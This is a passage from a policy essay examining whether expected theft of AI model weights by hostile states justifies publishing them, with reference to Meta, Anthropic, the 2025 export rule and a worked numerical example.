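The history of the atomic bomb supports Andreessen's worry but gives little support to either publication or nationalisation. Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and what they stole helped the Soviet Union build its own weapons sooner. Los Alamos was already a government project with military guards, so government control did not prevent the theft. The United States did not respond by publishing its bomb designs. The Soviet Union had them, but many other governments did not, and almost nobody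 would have had a peaceful use for them.

The same fear of theft can therefore lead to several policies, depending on what else one believes.

| Policy | What one must also believe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Other users would do little harm, or would soon have an equal model anyway | Criminals and weaker states get the model too |
| Nationalise the developer | AI is extremely dangerous, and the government would guard it better | Spies have robbed government projects as well |
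| Improve security | Better protection would stop or delay thieves at a bearable cost | A top-tier state may still get in |
| Do not build the model | Its theft would do more harm than the model would do good | A rival may build one itself |

### Not building what cannot be kept

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the last of these conclusions, replying to Zuckerberg that if companies cannot keep secrets, the world needs some way to stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

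In the first invented example, 100 units of possible harm come from a top-tier state and 20 from everyone else. The example shows why the premise can support this conclusion as easily as it supports publication.

| | Theft has a 0.9 chance | Theft is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the developer builds the model and withholds it | 92 | 102 |
| Expected harm if the developer builds the model and publishes it | 120 | 120 |
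| Harm that publishing adds | 28 | 18 |

As theft becomes more certain, publishing the weights adds less harm, but building the model does more. An advocate who counts only the change from 28 to 18 takes theft into account in the decision to publish the model but not in the earlier decision to train it. The developer makes both decisions and can foresee the theft when it decides to train.

These figures do not show that the developer should stop. If customers would gain 150 units of benefit from the closed model, building it would be worthwhile even when theft is certain. The conclusion applies only to models whose theft would be disastrous.

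A more serious difficulty is that a rival may build an equal model itself. If China would do so four months later, an American company that refuses to build one prevents only the harm that China would do with a stolen copy in those four months. Meanwhile, American defenders would have nothing comparable. This is why Mowshowitz wanted a way to stop anyone from building such a system. That would take an agreement between rival governments and a way to check that both kept it, and the theft argument makes neither easier to achieve.

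Meta once had a rule somewhat like this conclusion. The first version of its safety framework, from February 2025, listed "Stop" as the measure for a critical-risk model. In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", which allows development to continue if the company judges the catastrophic risks acceptable. Meta can still decide not to build a model under the new rule, but it has more discretion.

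Zuckerberg has rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, he told the Financial Times that AI could "be engineered with normal guardrails and built responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable. Guardrails would not bind a state that had stolen the weights, so someone who regards such theft as almost inevitable needs another answer for the most dangerous models. They might argue that a stolen model wouldn't be dangerous enough to matter, or that American defences would cope.

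### Developers that keep their models closed

The same test applies to the companies that warn most about espionage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that people were surely trying to steal AI companies' technical secrets and might be succeeding. Two months later Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was designed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated state programmes aimed specifically at the company, and Anthropic has continued to train stronger models.

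Keeping those models closed is consistent with all of this. Security that stops everyone except a few intelligence services still keeps the weights from nearly everyone, and Anthropic did not promise more. Meta, which now also keeps its best model closed, promises to protect critical-risk weights only as far as is feasible and practicable. Neither commitment guarantees that a top-tier state could not take the weights.

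The risk of theft is hard to reconcile with the argument that American companies must build stronger models to stay ahead of China. If China can steal each new model soon after an American company finishes it, the company is also supplying China. To justify continuing, the company has to believe that a thief would gain much less from the model than its owner does. There are reasons to think so, such as the thief's need for secrecy and China's shortage of chips. But neither depends on the quality of the American model, so a better model does not by itself secure the lead.

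Before training a model, a closed developer that takes its own warnings seriously should therefore assess what a hostile state would do with a copy that has no safeguards. Testing only the safeguarded version would miss this. The developer should also be able to say at what point the danger from theft would make it stop. A company that warns of theft when it asks for chip controls but leaves theft out of its own training decisions applies the premise as selectively as any advocate of open release.

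### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied different rules to the weights of closed and published models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was well below that limit, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

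The rule exempted published weights. A company could therefore need a licence to send a model to one foreign data centre but not to publish it for anyone in the world to download. This looks absurd if the rule's only purpose was to keep powerful models out of China. Developers could also avoid the control by publishing their weights, although few would give away their most valuable product just to avoid applying for a licence.

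The officials observed that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. They did not defend the exemption by saying that China would steal the models anyway. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published model, which follows the same logic as the foreign availability test.

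The government evidently thought secrecy still had value for the strongest closed models. The rule set security requirements for approved data centres abroad, which would have been pointless if theft were inevitable. The government protected some weights but allowed others to be published, and it justified the difference by comparing capabilities and benefits.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. It did not claim that spies had made controls on weights useless, so the withdrawal does not support the theft argument. Thirteen months later the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which shows that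 it still thought access to a closed model was worth controlling.

### The best defence of selective use

An advocate can reply that publishing some secrets while guarding others is consistent, because secrets differ in value, in how easy they are to steal, and in who would benefit from their publication.

Zuckerberg's support for controls on chips is consistent with the premise that model weights will be stolen anyway, because such controls can work fairly well even if secrecy about weights does not. Smugglers get some restricted chips into China, but a country needs chips in large numbers. If it wants 100,000 and smugglers bring in 20,000, the controls have still kept out four-fifths of them. A thief who copies a model's weights once has the whole model and can make more copies for almost nothing. Platformer points out that the chip controls also give Meta's open models an advantage over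 Chinese ones, which is a reason to examine Zuckerberg's motives but does not make his positions inconsistent.

The same reply can justify much of what Meta does. Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion weights, and stronger open models already existed when Meta published it. Universities and small firms can use it lawfully in many ways. Strangers have almost no lawful use for passwords and customer records, so publishing those would do harm and almost no good. Even keeping Muse Wonder closed is defensible if it is much more capable than any model others can download.

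Zuckerberg's defence of distillation needs a similar distinction. Meta made Glimmer by distilling its own model, Muse Spark 1.2, and Zuckerberg wrote in August that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". Less than three weeks earlier, Meta had signed the open letter that asked for legal measures against unlawful extraction through distillation. The two positions are compatible if "unlawful" covers using fake accounts or breaking contracts, but not ordinary learning from a model's answers. Platformer notes that Meta would benefit from legal protection for distillation because it could then train its models on the leading laboratories' work.

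Each of these distinctions is reasonable, but none follows from the claim that rivals will steal the model. Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder both came from Meta in the same month. Wonder is more capable, so spies have at least as much reason to want it. If likely theft were enough to justify publication, the case for publishing Wonder would be at least as strong. Meta published only the weaker model, and to defend that choice it has to compare what each model can do, who else would get it, how much lawful users would gain and what Meta would lose in sales.

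If a state would probably steal a model anyway, releasing the weights adds less harm from that state. The other harms of release are unchanged, so an advocate still has to weigh them, and has to weigh them again for the next model, even if the spies are just as capable.
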